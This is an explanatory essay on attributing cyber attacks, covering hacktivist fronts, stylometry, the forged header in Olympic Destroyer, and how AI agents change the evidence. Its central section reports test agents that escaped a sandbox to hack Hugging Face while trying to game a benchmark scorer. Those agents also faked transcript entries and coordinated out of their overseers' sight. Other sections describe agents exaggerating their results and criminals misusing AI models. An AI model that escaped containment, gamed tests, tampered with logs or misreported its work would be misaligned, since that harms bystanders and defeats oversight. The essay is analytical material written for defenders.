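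Plotting the topics over time showed that groups aligned with Russia began their attacks as Russia invaded Ukraine, while groups on Ukraine's side took a few months to retaliate consistently. Cohen sees such patterns as clues to the mission an intelligence agency has given an account. They are weak evidence of who controls the account, since a sincere Russian patriot would also have started posting about Ukraine in February 2022.

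The second method was stylometry, the study of how people write. For this, Cohen kept the original languages, hashtags and emojis. A program measured nearly 200 features, such as vocabulary, sentence length, punctuation and small words like prepositions, which writers choose largely without thinking. Cohen combined the results into a profile for each account and drew a network connecting accounts with similar profiles.

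CARR, Solntsepek and a third Russian group, XakNet, had very similar writing styles. This agreed with earlier reports by Google's security firm Mandiant that all three were personas of Sandworm. Two groups that Mandiant had not mentioned, JustEvil and NoName057(16), were also somewhat similar to them. Cohen found further clusters among groups that target Israel and Albania and among groups that focus on Iran. He also found signs that accounts had changed hands. The IT Army of Ukraine's account once cheered on Egypt's football team in Arabic, then switched to attacks on Russia after the invasion, which suggests that somebody had bought it or taken it over.

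The NoName057(16) result may have a simple explanation, which is that a former CARR administrator helps to lead the group. According to Trellix's *Hacktivist Groups*, she described herself on Telegram as its channel coordinator. If she wrote for both groups, their similar style is evidence about her and only weak evidence about Russian military intelligence.

Cohen acknowledges the study's limits. Platforms keep banning these accounts, so the record has gaps, and it is often hard to tell a real account from a fan page or copycat. The data leave out what groups post on their own websites or send directly to journalists. Unrelated authors may share writing habits, the software may handle some languages badly, and someone can, with effort, imitate another group's style.

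A bigger problem is that nearly all the accounts were already under suspicion, so the study had no comparison set of activists known to be independent. Without one, nobody can tell how often two unrelated Russian groups would look alike by chance, and Cohen gives no error rate. Because he kept the hashtags, some of the apparent similarity in style may be similarity in subject. The agreement with Mandiant is encouraging but covers only three personas.

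### Targets and money

Attackers' choices of what to hit or steal are useful evidence because they can't easily disguise those choices without giving up what they want. A spying program called Ouroboros searched infected computers for the terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue", which would hardly interest criminals looking for credit card numbers. A service that wants Saudi documents has to break into Saudi computers, whatever name it uses. But several governments may want the same documents.

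With hacktivists, investigators can also compare the targets with the group's stated cause. SentinelOne suggests asking where a group came from, what it does after its first attack, how it knew whom to attack, and who ought to have been harmed but wasn't. It considers the Belarusian Cyber Partisans to be probably real activists. They have a track record, use mostly ordinary tools, and say they find government targets with the help of current and former security officers.

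Such questions can mislead investigators. The same researcher at SentinelOne once suspected, from soft indicators, that the Yemen Cyber Army was a front for Russia's Sofacy. The FBI later linked the name to an Iranian company, Emennet Pasargad, but only for activity in 2018, three years after the Saudi break-ins, and someone else could have taken over the name in between. Operators also learn what investigators look for. A persona with no past used to be suspicious, but in *Hacktivism and War*, a 2025 talk for SentinelLabs, Walter lists consistent messaging over several years among the signs of the more serious actors, most of whom he believes work for states.

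Investigators may be able to trace payments for servers and domain names to a person, unless the seller accepts cryptocurrency without checking the buyer's identity. A persona's lack of interest in money can also be evidence. Trellix describes an Iranian persona, Moses Staff, that encrypts its victims' files but never asks for a ransom. That makes ordinary crime unlikely, but it doesn't distinguish a state from a sincere activist, since neither needs the ransom.

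### Olympic Destroyer

On the opening day of the 2018 Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, a program called Olympic Destroyer wiped computers connected with the Games. Some security firms saw similarities to the work of Chinese hackers or of Lazarus, the North Korean group behind Guardians of Peace. Kaspersky, a Russian company with access to an infected hotel server, found what looked like much better evidence against North Korea. Its research blog, Securelist, describes the rest of the investigation.

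The wiper in Olympic Destroyer had the same "Rich header" as earlier programs by Bluenoroff, a branch of Lazarus. Microsoft's programming tools insert this block of data into most Windows programs. It records which versions of the tools were used and how many parts each one produced. Microsoft has never documented it, and few people look at it. The match suggested that the same people had built the wiper and the earlier programs on the same system. The attackers and Bluenoroff also deleted files in similar ways, though Kaspersky considered that a weak link.

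The analysts then found that the header did not match the program. According to the header, the programmers had used Visual Studio 6, a Microsoft product from the 1990s. But the program referred to a Windows component that did not exist when Visual Studio 6 came out, and its start-up code was of a type that only Visual Studio 2010 produces. When the analysts built nearly identical code with the 2010 version, they got a completely different header. Somebody had copied the header from a Bluenoroff program into this one.

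A second copy of the wiper supported this conclusion. Someone in France had uploaded it to a malware-scanning service on the afternoon of the attack. If its timestamp is right, the attackers compiled it less than two hours after they hit the hotels. They had removed an hour's delay before the computers shut down. Its header was genuine, apparently because they were in a hurry and forgot to forge it.

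The forgers were counting on skilled analysts to find the header, because nobody else would have noticed it. Kaspersky's *The Olympic False Flag* left open who was responsible, but noted that the attackers used a privacy service and a hosting firm that both accept Bitcoin, and that Sofacy had done the same. CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre, records in its case file *Olympic Destroyer (2018)* that the British government publicly blamed Russia in October 2020.

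The Japan Times (2018) quoted the Kaspersky researcher Vitaly Kamluk as saying that attribution was "not just difficult, it's getting impossible". That was too gloomy, since his own colleagues had exposed the forgery within a month. But they could do so because the forgers had left a contradiction in the file. If the forgers had built the whole wiper with the old tools, its header would have matched its contents. Mistaken attribution can have serious consequences. *Wave your false flags! Deception tactics muddying attribution in targeted attacks* (2016) points out that governments may retaliate based on a security firm's report, and that some attackers may want to provoke retaliation against someone else.

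### How much a forgeable clue is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief in light of evidence, shows how forgery weakens a clue. Suppose investigators think state A is as likely as not to have carried out an attack. They then find a clue that appears in 80 percent of A's attacks and 10 percent of everyone else's. In 100 attacks by A and 100 by others, the clue would appear 80 times and 10 times. A is responsible for 80 of those 90 attacks, so the investigators' belief in A should rise from 0.5 to 0.89. If others forge the clue, it appears in more of their attacks, and the belief should rise less.

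If the others plant the clue in 40 of their 100 attacks, and it appears by chance in 10 percent of the remaining 60, it appears in 46 of their attacks. A is then responsible for 80 of the 126 attacks with the clue, or about 63 percent.

| How often others plant the clue | How often it appears in their attacks | Belief in A after finding it |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 0.10 | 0.89 |
| 40% of attacks | 0.46 | 0.63 |
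| 80% of attacks | 0.82 | 0.49 |

At 80 percent the clue is worth nothing, because it is now about as common in other people's attacks as in A's.

Collecting more weak clues helps less when a forger could have planted them together. If two clues of this kind occur independently and nobody plants them, finding both raises belief in A to 0.98. If others plant both clues in 40 percent of their attacks, finding both raises belief only to 0.61, slightly less than finding one does. A forger who copies one clue can usually copy another at the same time, so a persona's working hours, keyboard settings and slang may amount to only one piece of evidence even when all three point to A.

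Nobody knows how often clues are planted in real cases, but investigators can judge how hard a given clue would be to fake. Changing a clock or a language setting takes a minute, while copying a Rich header takes some expertise. Using a rare private wiper requires getting hold of it first, and keeping up the same interests and the same servers for years takes a great deal of work. Investigators should rely mostly on evidence that is hard to fake and use easily faked clues to suggest where to look for it.

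### Intercepts, informants and confidence levels

Private communications within the sponsoring organisation are among the hardest evidence to fake, because a forger would have to stage them for an eavesdropper whose presence is meant to be secret. They can also reveal who gave the order, which servers and code almost never do. In 1998 US officials discovered that hackers had been stealing information from the Defense Department, NASA, universities and others, in a case they called Moonlight Maze. The digital traces were not enough, so investigators also used intercepted communications, human sources and past aerial images of suspected buildings, which they checked for recently installed communications equipment. Rid and Buchanan report that this wider evidence allowed investigators to attribute the break-ins to the Russian government with reasonable certainty.

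In an interview carried by the Carnegie Endowment (2017), Tim Maurer said that very few states could attribute cyber attacks with high confidence. He added that a state might therefore leave a trail on purpose, knowing that one particular rival could read it. Informants can lie, and a government that relies on secret sources usually has to ask the public to trust it, as happened after the Sony attack.

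Rid and Buchanan argue that governments should publish more of their evidence, since outside experts can check it and add to it. Attackers' response to being exposed can be evidence too. After Kaspersky exposed the spying program Careto, its operators shut it down within an hour, whereas the operators of Flame, another spying program, took nearly two weeks. A slow shutdown may mean that a large bureaucracy had to approve it.

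Investigators are rarely certain, so they attach a confidence level to their conclusions, separate from their estimate of how likely each conclusion is. If they conclude "probably state A" with low confidence, they think A was probably responsible, but their evidence is thin or their reasoning depends on assumptions nobody has checked. An analyst can say with high confidence that the odds are even, if good sources support both explanations equally. A low-confidence judgement may change completely when one new document turns up.

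Trellix assigns 20 hacktivist names to Emennet Pasargad with "medium confidence". The groups have accounts on several platforms, post well-made graphics with similar imagery, attack poorly protected websites in similar ways, and prefer to steal and leak data. All of this is easy to copy, and competent activists might share most of it by chance, so "medium" seems too high if these traits are the only evidence. Readers of such reports should look at the evidence before the label, particularly as companies do not all use the labels in the same way.

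States have become better at attribution since Moonlight Maze, and Egloff writes in *Publicly attributing cyber attacks* that, contrary to common belief, much of the significant activity has been attributed. Rid and Buchanan expect the quality of an attribution to depend on the investigators' skills, resources and time, and on the attacker's sophistication. They also place some hope in attackers reliably making mistakes. One leader of the hacking collective Anonymous, who otherwise always hid his internet address, once forgot to do so in a chat room the FBI was watching.

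## An agent with no known owner: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026 a large group of AI agents broke into Hugging Face's live systems. Nobody had ordered the attack or tried to hide whose agents they were, yet for a week after it ended Hugging Face did not know that OpenAI had deployed them. OpenAI had not known either. When attackers use a hacktivist front, investigators face both thin evidence and people who want to mislead them. No person was misleading anyone in this case, so it gives an idea of how hard it is to trace an agent even without a front.

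### From the break-in to the admission

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. The test, ExploitGym, asks an agent to find and exploit a flaw in a piece of software. OpenAI ran the agents in an isolated environment without direct internet access, and it had switched off some of the safeguards on its commercial models to measure their full ability. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model has ever solved, and agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat.

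On July 8 agents reached the internet through a flaw in Artifactory, a program that supplied them with software packages. The next day they took over a program belonging to a customer of the cloud company Modal and used it as their base. Modal's technology chief confirmed that hack in Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026). Between July 11 and 13 the agents broke into Hugging Face's production systems, which serve its users, gained administrator access and copied private source code.

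On July 16 Hugging Face disclosed the break-in and attributed it to an autonomous agent system that seemed to be built on a harness for security research (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company did not know which model the agents used and named no owner. It had reported the attack to law enforcement.

The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, wanting to know, according to its August technical report, whether the intrusion had affected its own data. By then it had plenty of reason to suspect its agents. On June 27 its staff had traced suspicious network scanning to an ExploitGym run and let the run continue. On July 5 they had found that someone had taken over Artifactory with administrator rights, and the staff rebuilt it. OpenAI still did not recognise its agents in the fairly accurate description that Hugging Face had published.

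On July 19 a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to odd activity in its research systems, where agents in a later test run were breaking into one machine after another. Staff began stopping the tests that afternoon but did not connect the activity to Hugging Face until July 20. OpenAI (2026) publicly admitted responsibility on July 21.

Reuters' *OpenAI failed to detect rogue AI agent for days, sources say* (2026) gives a slightly different timeline. Hugging Face co-founder Thomas Wolf and three other people said the companies first talked about the hack on or around July 20. Both versions can be true if the contact on July 17 was a routine customer inquiry. OpenAI told Reuters the article contained "several inaccuracies" but did not identify them.

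OpenAI found the answer through an alert unrelated to Hugging Face. It says that the agents' attacks on OpenAI's own infrastructure played no part in the break-in. Had the agents not carried out those attacks after July 13, OpenAI might have taken much longer to investigate.

### What made the match

The agents had been keeping stolen data and tools in an account at an outside storage service, which OpenAI calls "Organization 1". The account belonged to an ordinary user whose login details the agents had found online. On July 20 OpenAI's staff searched the files saved from that account, found passwords and digital keys to Hugging Face's systems, and contacted Hugging Face so that it could replace them.

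Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, because its own investigation had shown that the attacker had taken them. It also told OpenAI that it had found the hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server and the same Organization 1 account during that investigation.

The overlapping credentials suggested a link, but agents had picked up some Hugging Face credentials from public web pages, where other hackers could have found them too. OpenAI took the overlap to mean only that the two companies might be investigating the same incident. The hostname alone would have been weak evidence. An attacker can plant a name, as the makers of Olympic Destroyer planted a North Korean header, and a genuine server name may appear because somebody has hacked the server. If Hugging Face had already noticed the hostname on July 16, it had good reason not to accuse OpenAI. The storage account was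 stronger evidence of a link, because the two companies had independently found the same obscure account.

Together the three links are strong evidence that the attack came from OpenAI's network, because a forger would have had to plant matching traces in two companies' records. But a hacker who had broken into OpenAI and attacked Hugging Face from there would have left the same traces. OpenAI could rule that out because its transcripts showed that its own agents had carried out the attack.

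### What 17,600 recorded actions could not answer

Hugging Face had an unusual amount of evidence about the intrusion. While it was fighting the intrusion, it retrieved some of the agents' logs from the hijacked program on Modal. It matched the commands in them to its own records and eventually reconstructed about 17,600 actions, from the early hours of July 9 to the afternoon of July 13. The agents had encrypted much of what they sent and split it into pieces, but Hugging Face deciphered most of it.

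Hugging Face used AI to investigate the intrusion. The commercial models it tried first refused to process the attack commands because their safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, a model with openly published weights, on its own machines and finished in hours work that would usually take days.

The full technical timeline came out on July 27, after OpenAI's admission, but the July 16 disclosure already mentioned more than 17,000 recorded events. So Hugging Face seems to have had nearly the whole log when it wrote that it did not know which model was behind the attack.

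| Question | What Hugging Face's evidence showed | What OpenAI's records added |
|---|---|---|
| Which machines acted? | A hijacked program on Modal, some public web services, and a link to an OpenAI server | The agents were running in OpenAI's test environment |
| Which agent, on which model? | An autonomous agent system on an unknown model | About 700 agents on two OpenAI models |
| Which vendor account? | Nothing | There was no customer account, because OpenAI was running its own models |
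| Which deployer? | A possible lead in the hostname | OpenAI |
| Which sponsor? | Nothing | OpenAI was running the test for itself |

The machines that Hugging Face could see mostly belonged to bystanders. OpenAI counted four accounts on four outside services that its agents got into during the incident. The agents used one as a relay and one for storage, and only read data in the other two. The owners were as innocent as Karen, the computer owner in Lin's example. Dubach recounts in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that on July 30 Hugging Face corrected what it had published about third parties, and the corrected text makes clear that the maintainers of ExploitGym had no part in running OpenAI's test.

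Hugging Face was sure, correctly, that an agent was responsible, but it could only suggest that the model was either a commercial one whose safeguards someone had bypassed or an openly available one with no restrictions. Neither suggestion was right, because an unreleased research model that only a few OpenAI employees used did most of the work. It had help from GPT-5.6 Sol, which was already on sale but ran here with reduced safeguards. Outsiders could not have recognised the research model from its behaviour because none of them had ever used it.

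The log was also poor evidence of motive. In its timeline, which Schneier (2026) quotes at length in *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face*, Hugging Face concluded that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions. This was reasonable because the only customer content the agents had read was five datasets that seemed to be connected with ExploitGym and a similar test. OpenAI gave much the same explanation on July 21.

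Three outside researchers then spent a total of six days at OpenAI reading the transcripts. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), found that the agents probably attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how an automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the secret codes that counted as correct answers, but they wrongly believed the scorer would also check how they had obtained the codes. About 1,200 agents had been discussing this on a message board they had improvised inside Artifactory. Hugging Face could see the break-in but not the message board, and its timeline describes the attacker as "the agent".

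The deployer's records are also imperfect evidence. The agents experimented with falsifying their own transcripts to fool the scorer. Wijk and colleagues found small-scale faking of entries in about 7 percent of the transcripts they examined. OpenAI says that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. The two statements are hard to reconcile unless they concern different copies of the record. The agents were apparently not trying to deceive human investigators, but an agent that wanted to could use the same methods.

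### If OpenAI had kept quiet

OpenAI came forward the day after it found the match, so any account of what would have happened if it had stayed silent is inference. Its role would probably have come out eventually. Hugging Face had already gone to law enforcement, and its evidence contained the name of an OpenAI server. American investigators could have demanded records from OpenAI, Modal and the storage service. Several people with knowledge of the investigation were also talking to Reuters within days of the admission. But identifying OpenAI this way could easily have taken months, and the victim of a smaller attack might not have got as much help.

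A denial would have been harder to overcome. OpenAI could have said that an unknown hacker had taken over its Artifactory server and used it to attack Hugging Face. Part of that would have been true, since an intruder had taken over the server through flaws unknown to the server's maker. The 17,600 actions could not have disproved the rest. Investigators would have needed the transcripts, or an employee willing to describe them. A canary (a signal planted for the agent to read, so that the vendor can later find it in its records) would not have helped much, because the vendor searching the records would have been the suspect.

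Schneier, a security expert, thinks the attack would have caused an international crisis if the model had come from a Chinese company. Hugging Face's log could have looked much the same, but the American authorities could not have forced the company to hand over its transcripts. The company could also have admitted the agents were its own and called the attack an accident, and outsiders would have had no way to check. OpenAI's claim that the attack was unintended is easier to believe because outside researchers read the transcripts, though OpenAI decided whether to give them access and could redact non-public information from their report.

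OpenAI did not know everything its agents had done, and later discoveries give some idea of what happens when a deployer does not speak up. Claims Journal's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Probed Hugging Face for Weaknesses* (2026) reports that in September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found traces of earlier activity. Agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and, as early as May 13, used them to send oddly formatted files to Hugging Face's servers, apparently to look for weaknesses. OpenAI's technical report had mentioned that agents used one user's credential that day to search for a biology file, but the researchers thought the probing went further. Neither they nor OpenAI found evidence that it was part of the July attack.

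Tom Hegel of SentinelOne said that the activity matched the agents' known behaviour "to a tee", and a researcher at the Nightingale Collective, an AI safety group, agreed with the attribution. The group had itself found malicious activity on RubyGems, a site that distributes software packages. According to two people familiar with the case, OpenAI's employees learned that their AI was responsible only through this discovery.

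So outsiders can sometimes identify an agent's deployer before the deployer does. But these researchers could compare other incidents with one large attack that OpenAI had admitted, which Hugging Face could not do in July. Without the admission, they might still have linked several incidents to the same unknown actor, much as Check Point linked the attack on Iran's railways to Indra without establishing who Indra was. Matching behaviour also has the same weakness as Check Point's study of writing styles, since nobody has measured how often two unrelated agents would behave alike by chance. Chance matches are more likely when many deployers use the same model.

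### A smaller case, with nothing to compare

The attack piece that the agent MJ Rathbun published about Scott Shambaugh in February 2026 did far less damage than the Hugging Face intrusion, and Shambaugh got much less help finding out who was responsible. He had only public evidence: the article, which accused him of bias and "gatekeeping", the exchange about the code he had turned down, and the activity of the GitHub account crabby-rathbun.

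Even so, Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI, noticed a string of crab, shrimp and lobster emoji in the account's profile. Enthusiasts of OpenClaw, a program for running a personal AI agent, use the same theme, and he concluded that the agent was running on it. But anyone can install OpenClaw, and it works with models from many vendors, so identifying the harness narrowed down neither the model nor the deployer. The emoji would also have been very easy to fake.

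In both cases the deployer came forward, but only OpenAI's confession was easy to check. Hugging Face could compare what OpenAI told it with credentials, a hostname and an account in its own records. Shambaugh had only the operator's anonymous message and the agent's personality file, which somebody could have written afterwards. GitHub presumably has login records for the agent's account, but the police have little reason to ask for them over an insulting article.

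## What AI agents remove from the evidence and what they add

Investigators who connect a front to a state rely heavily on human habits, such as how skilfully the hackers work, how they write, and when they work and take breaks. If an agent does most of the work, the victim mainly sees patterns produced by a model and the software around it. The operator's own habits still show in the instructions, settings and notes behind the agent, but these are usually on a machine the victim can't reach or in a vendor's files.

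### Skill

Otto (2026) recounts in *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* that for decades investigators took a sophisticated attack as a sign of a state and a crude one as a sign of amateurs or petty criminals. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that sophistication "has stopped being a reliable signal of who is behind an operation", based on operations that Anthropic shut down on its Claude models between December 2025 and August 2026.

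One of them was the work of a single French-speaking hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029 (GTG stands for Generative Threat Group, its label for people it observes abusing AI). In the spring of 2026 this person targeted 42 organisations, mostly connected with European politics, and got into the internal systems of at least 14. Claude helped develop an attack on a previously undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. The hacktivist also took about 140,000 records from a campaign platform and built a search engine for looking up, by name, people linked to a political movement.

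The campaign ran for a month entirely on stolen API keys, the codes that let a customer's software use a vendor's model. The vendor's log then shows the key's owner, an innocent customer, as the user. This is why Anthropic lists "cover" among the benefits of stealing a key.

Two operators in another group, GTG-10007, were undergraduates at a university in Hunan, China. In one month, one of the group's automated workflows produced more than a dozen possible zero-days (flaws unknown to the software's maker) in network equipment. Affiliates of the criminal collective ShinyHunters went from one stolen developer credential to full control of a company's cloud systems in about three hours. Anthropic also describes a Russian espionage operation, GTG-20006, and says the hacktivist, the criminals and the spies all worked in much the same way.

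These cases are good evidence that impressive work no longer points to a state. They are weaker evidence of how often lone operators manage such work, because Anthropic chose them as its most notable cases. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) study a broader sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned over a year. The median account used AI for 16 techniques from a standard catalogue of hacking methods, a range that they think might have suggested a well-resourced operation five years earlier. They also found that technical skill correlated only weakly (0.28, where 1 would be a perfect correlation) with the other parts of their risk score. But that score measures how dangerous somebody is, not whether a state employs them.

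Crude attacks have become harder to interpret too. Acronis' *BOSSAI* describes a lone operator in Taiwan whose agents made frequent mistakes, partly because he had to use weak models running on his own machines. A state agency that hosted its own models for secrecy might look just as clumsy.

### Language and writing style

An agent can write to its victims in languages that its operator doesn't speak. Anthropic traced about 70 fake local news sites to a French advertising agency that had used Claude to publish at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. Anyone can now also get convincing slang from a model, so a clue like the Spanish slang in the Careto spying program is easier to fake and therefore much weaker evidence.

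Writing style also becomes weaker evidence when a model writes the posts, because the model makes most of the small choices that Check Point Research measured, unless its operator specifies them. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking operator in the Central African Republic who wrote for a radio station that the Wagner Group had created. The operator told Claude to remove the formatting habits that make text look machine-written, and collected posts from pro-Russian Telegram channels to analyse and copy their style. Two accounts in that network might therefore sound alike because one imitates the other, and one author could write in ten different styles.

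The style of code can also suggest that AI wrote it. In May, Google Threat Intelligence Group (2026) reported on the first zero-day attack code that it believed hackers had developed with AI. According to the security blog Hive Security, the code had long explanatory notes and tidy, textbook formatting that human attackers almost never use. This is fair evidence that AI wrote the code, but it hardly narrows the list of suspects. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told ITPro that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity".

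The operator's own language tends to survive in places not meant for the public. Cisco Talos, a security research team, found that one operator used the letter "w" for ten thousand, after the Chinese character for that number. In November 2026, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) disclosed a system that Google calls exploit_agent, which studies new security fixes to identify the flaws they repair, then exploits those flaws. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that the attribution to Russian speakers rests on Russian comments in the code. One comment, in a configuration file, tells the user to enter API keys there rather than in a chat.

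A note like that has some value as evidence because it is dull and written for a colleague rather than an investigator. But a forger could easily ask a model to write dull comments in Russian.

### Working hours

AI agents work without the lunch breaks taken by the Chinese army officers whom US prosecutors charged in 2014. GTG-10007's systems for collecting intelligence and looking for flaws kept running while their owners were away, and GTG-20006's scheduled jobs renewed stolen access and copied victims' files with nobody present.

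People usually still make some of the decisions, though, and they do so during their waking hours. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a group, GTG-1002, that used Claude against about 30 organisations. Claude did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and testing a flaw, and a person then took two to ten minutes to review the result and approve the attack. The victim would see activity throughout, so only the timing of the approvals, which the vendor may have recorded, would reveal the operator's office hours.

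IntelFusions' *Exposed spy server reveals theft of Tajik defence files* (2026) describes a server used by Silent Lynx, a group that spies on governments in Central Asia. The security company CloudSEK found the server open to the internet, with an AI agent's logs on it. Every login and every message to the agent fell between 8 a.m. and 8 p.m. Kazakhstan time. This is a modest clue to the operators' location, because the same twelve-hour window is also daytime, give or take an hour, in Uzbekistan, Tajikistan and part of Russia. CloudSEK would not have had even this clue if the agent had run on a schedule.

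### Tools and consistency between victims

A rare tool can link two attacks, but much of the software for running attack agents is free. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *ARTEX and Friends* (2026) warns about hackers who use ARTEX and similar frameworks, which were built to test a system's defences. Another such framework, PentAGI, appeared in several of Anthropic's cases. Silent Lynx and the hackers described in *Thailand's Ministry of Finance Targeted With Hermes AI Agent Running Unattended* (2026) both used Hermes, an open-source agent, but that is not enough to connect them.

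The same goes for the choice of model. In *Chinese-Speaking Operator Uses AI Agents to Target Government and Education Systems* (2026), the security firm Hunt.io treats two campaigns by Chinese speakers as separate because their servers, other tools and targets differed, even though both relied on commercial AI models.

Consistency between attacks used to be one of the better clues to who was behind them, and it helped Check Point link Indra to the attack on Iran's railways. An AI framework can produce that consistency by itself. According to The Hacker News' *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), the security firm TrendAI found a server with files on at least 19 organisations, each with a report in the same format and an index of evidence. TrendAI concluded that the software, not the operator, had produced this uniformity. Anyone who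 installed CyberStrikeAI would presumably get similar reports. The framework has also turned up in attacks on Fortinet firewalls and, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft Details AI-Assisted ISP Attack That Compromised Three Peer Servers* (2026), in a break-in at an internet provider.

Agents can also destroy real consistency between a group's attacks. GTG-20006's agents checked whether security products had detected the group's malware and, if so, rewrote it until it evaded them. Any code its attacks shared therefore changed each time it was detected. Private malware can still be decisive evidence when its owner doesn't keep rewriting it, as the Silent Lynx case shows.

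Anthropic thinks the main difference between states and other attackers is now intent, which would make the choice of victims the most important clue left. The choice of victims probably is the most important clue, because it remains hard to disguise. But an agent can make this clue less reliable too. BOSSAI's agents worked through hundreds of organisations in eleven countries, with instructions not to bother their operator. They skipped a Honduran military base because they decided it was outside their assignment. In this case, asking who escaped harm, as SentinelOne does, would have revealed the agents' misunderstanding rather than the operator's interests.

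### What agents write down

A language model does not retain information between sessions by itself, so the software around it has to save notes and feed them back in. An agent that works for weeks therefore leaves a written record of its work. Claude kept files for GTG-1002 on the systems it had found, the passwords it had collected and the progress of each attack, so that another operator could take over. GTG-10007 saved target lists, stolen credentials and standing instructions between sessions. Human hackers also keep notes, but rarely as many or as well organized.

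The operator's prompts may be the most valuable of these records because a prompt that names the victim and the purpose can settle questions of motive that Hugging Face could not answer from the agents' actions alone. *Keep going, bro. You've got this!* (Biasini, 2026) analyses prompt logs that Cisco Talos collected from hackers' own machines, which had been running coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex.

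Configuration files contain decisions the operator made in advance. The Silent Lynx operator had set the agent to run certain destructive database commands without asking for confirmation. If the agent had wrecked a ministry's records, the operator could hardly have called it an unforeseeable accident.

Much of this material reaches investigators because somebody left a server open. The BOSSAI server held more than 90,000 files, including the agents' conversations and the operator's command history. The Silent Lynx operator told the agent to wipe its logs in early October, but the cleanup missed the folder that was open to the internet. In another case the agent made the mistake itself. Unit 42, the research team of the security firm Palo Alto Networks, could read an operator's session logs because the agent had started a file server in its home directory, which a human hacker would have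 had little reason to do.

A vendor can have records of an operation even when the operator is careful with servers. Anthropic can see an influence campaign during planning and target selection, long before a social media company sees the first post. It can't follow the campaign once the material leaves Claude, or see what an operator does with another company's model. A victim would also need a way to get the vendor to find the right records.

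Agents' records also contain errors. Claude often exaggerated its results to GTG-1002's operators and sometimes claimed to have obtained passwords that did not work. The Hacker News' *Taiwan-Based Hacker Used BOSSAI AI Agents to Steal Taipei Emergency Dispatch Records* (2026) mentions that one of BOSSAI's tools reported a critical flaw at a disaster-response centre where none existed. Investigators should therefore treat an agent's log as good evidence of what the agent was told to do, but check its claims of success against the victim's systems.

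Investigators may also have to work out which actions were the agent's. Baciu's *3AM Hits European Schools* describes a ransomware attack in which the security firm Bitdefender separated the parts that showed a person at the keyboard from those an agent had carried out. Classic clues such as typing mistakes and working hours still apply to the human parts.

### Five attributions compared

The five best-documented cases reached very different conclusions on very different evidence.

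| Case | Investigator | What the attribution rested on | How far it went |
|---|---|---|---|
| GTG-1002 | Anthropic, November 2025 | Activity on Claude accounts, with no published evidence about the sponsor | A Chinese state-sponsored group |
| GTG-20006 | Anthropic, September 2026 | A Russian speaker's online name, methods, choice of targets, and agreement with earlier public reporting | Espionage linked to the Russian state |
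| exploit_agent | Google, November 2026 | Russian comments in the code and a configuration file | Russian speakers, with no group or state named |
| Silent Lynx | CloudSEK, November 2026 | Malware code, one login from a home connection, working hours, instructions in Russian | The group with high confidence, Kazakhstan with medium confidence, no government |
| BOSSAI | Acronis, November 2026 | More than 90,000 files on the operator's own server | One person in Hualien City, Taiwan, with high confidence |

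Language is weak evidence of origin here. Both the exploit_agent developers and the Silent Lynx operator wrote in Russian, yet CloudSEK places Silent Lynx in Kazakhstan, where Russian is widely spoken. Google was right to say only "Russian-speaking". Its only other published lead was a list of victims, mostly French websites in media, entertainment and education, which does not suggest any particular government.

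The CloudSEK case depends mainly on conventional evidence. CloudSEK recognised the group by two pieces of malware, one of which contained a distinctive block of text. The operator usually connected through Tor, a network that hides a user's location, but on October 2 logged in once from a home internet connection in Kazakhstan and switched to a commercial privacy service four minutes later. That looks like a slip. Somebody could have staged it with a rented or hijacked home connection, but would have had to guess that CloudSEK would find the server. The agent's logs contributed the language of the instructions and part of the evidence on working hours.

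Antoniuk (2026), in *Kazakhstan-linked hackers used AI agent to spy on Central Asian governments*, notes that none of this establishes a connection to the Kazakh government. The strongest hint of one is that the group used a railway employee's login to take more than two thousand documents sent to or through Tajikistan's defence ministry, which few ordinary criminals would want. A month earlier, Shen (2026), in *Break the silence*, had described the group's interest in water and energy. The group's boundaries are also uncertain. Antoniuk gives YoroTrooper as another name for Silent Lynx, but IntelFusions' *Kazakh-linked spies stalk CIS ministries over water and fuel* (2026) reports that Talos still tracks the two separately because it has seen no direct overlap in their tools or servers.

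GTG-20006 has the strongest published evidence that a state was behind it. Anthropic's findings agree with public reporting that links the operator to Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western governments attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. The targets included more than two dozen Ukrainian government organisations, former senior Ukrainian officials and makers of drone parts. The operators spent days taking apart a stolen drone vision system to learn about its design and suppliers. A criminal could have sold the files, but the collection as a whole fits the interests of a country at war with Ukraine much better.

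BOSSAI is the only one of the five cases in which investigators traced the activity to one person with high confidence, and the only one in which they had access to nearly everything on the operator's machine. Commercial models had helped him build his system but mostly refused to carry out attacks, so he used self-hosted models for those. Acronis could not tell whether he had any affiliation, but presumes that he wanted money. Investigators did not publish a government order or a record of a government payment in any of the five cases.

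### The vendors and their critics

The GTG-1002 report is the easiest to criticise. Anthropic called the group Chinese and state-sponsored but published no evidence for either description, and no technical indicators, such as server addresses, that others could check. It also called the operation well-resourced and professionally coordinated. If those impressions contributed to the attribution, they should count for less now, because Anthropic has since argued that one person with an agent can give the same impression. Anthropic also has a commercial interest, since the report recommends Claude for defence.

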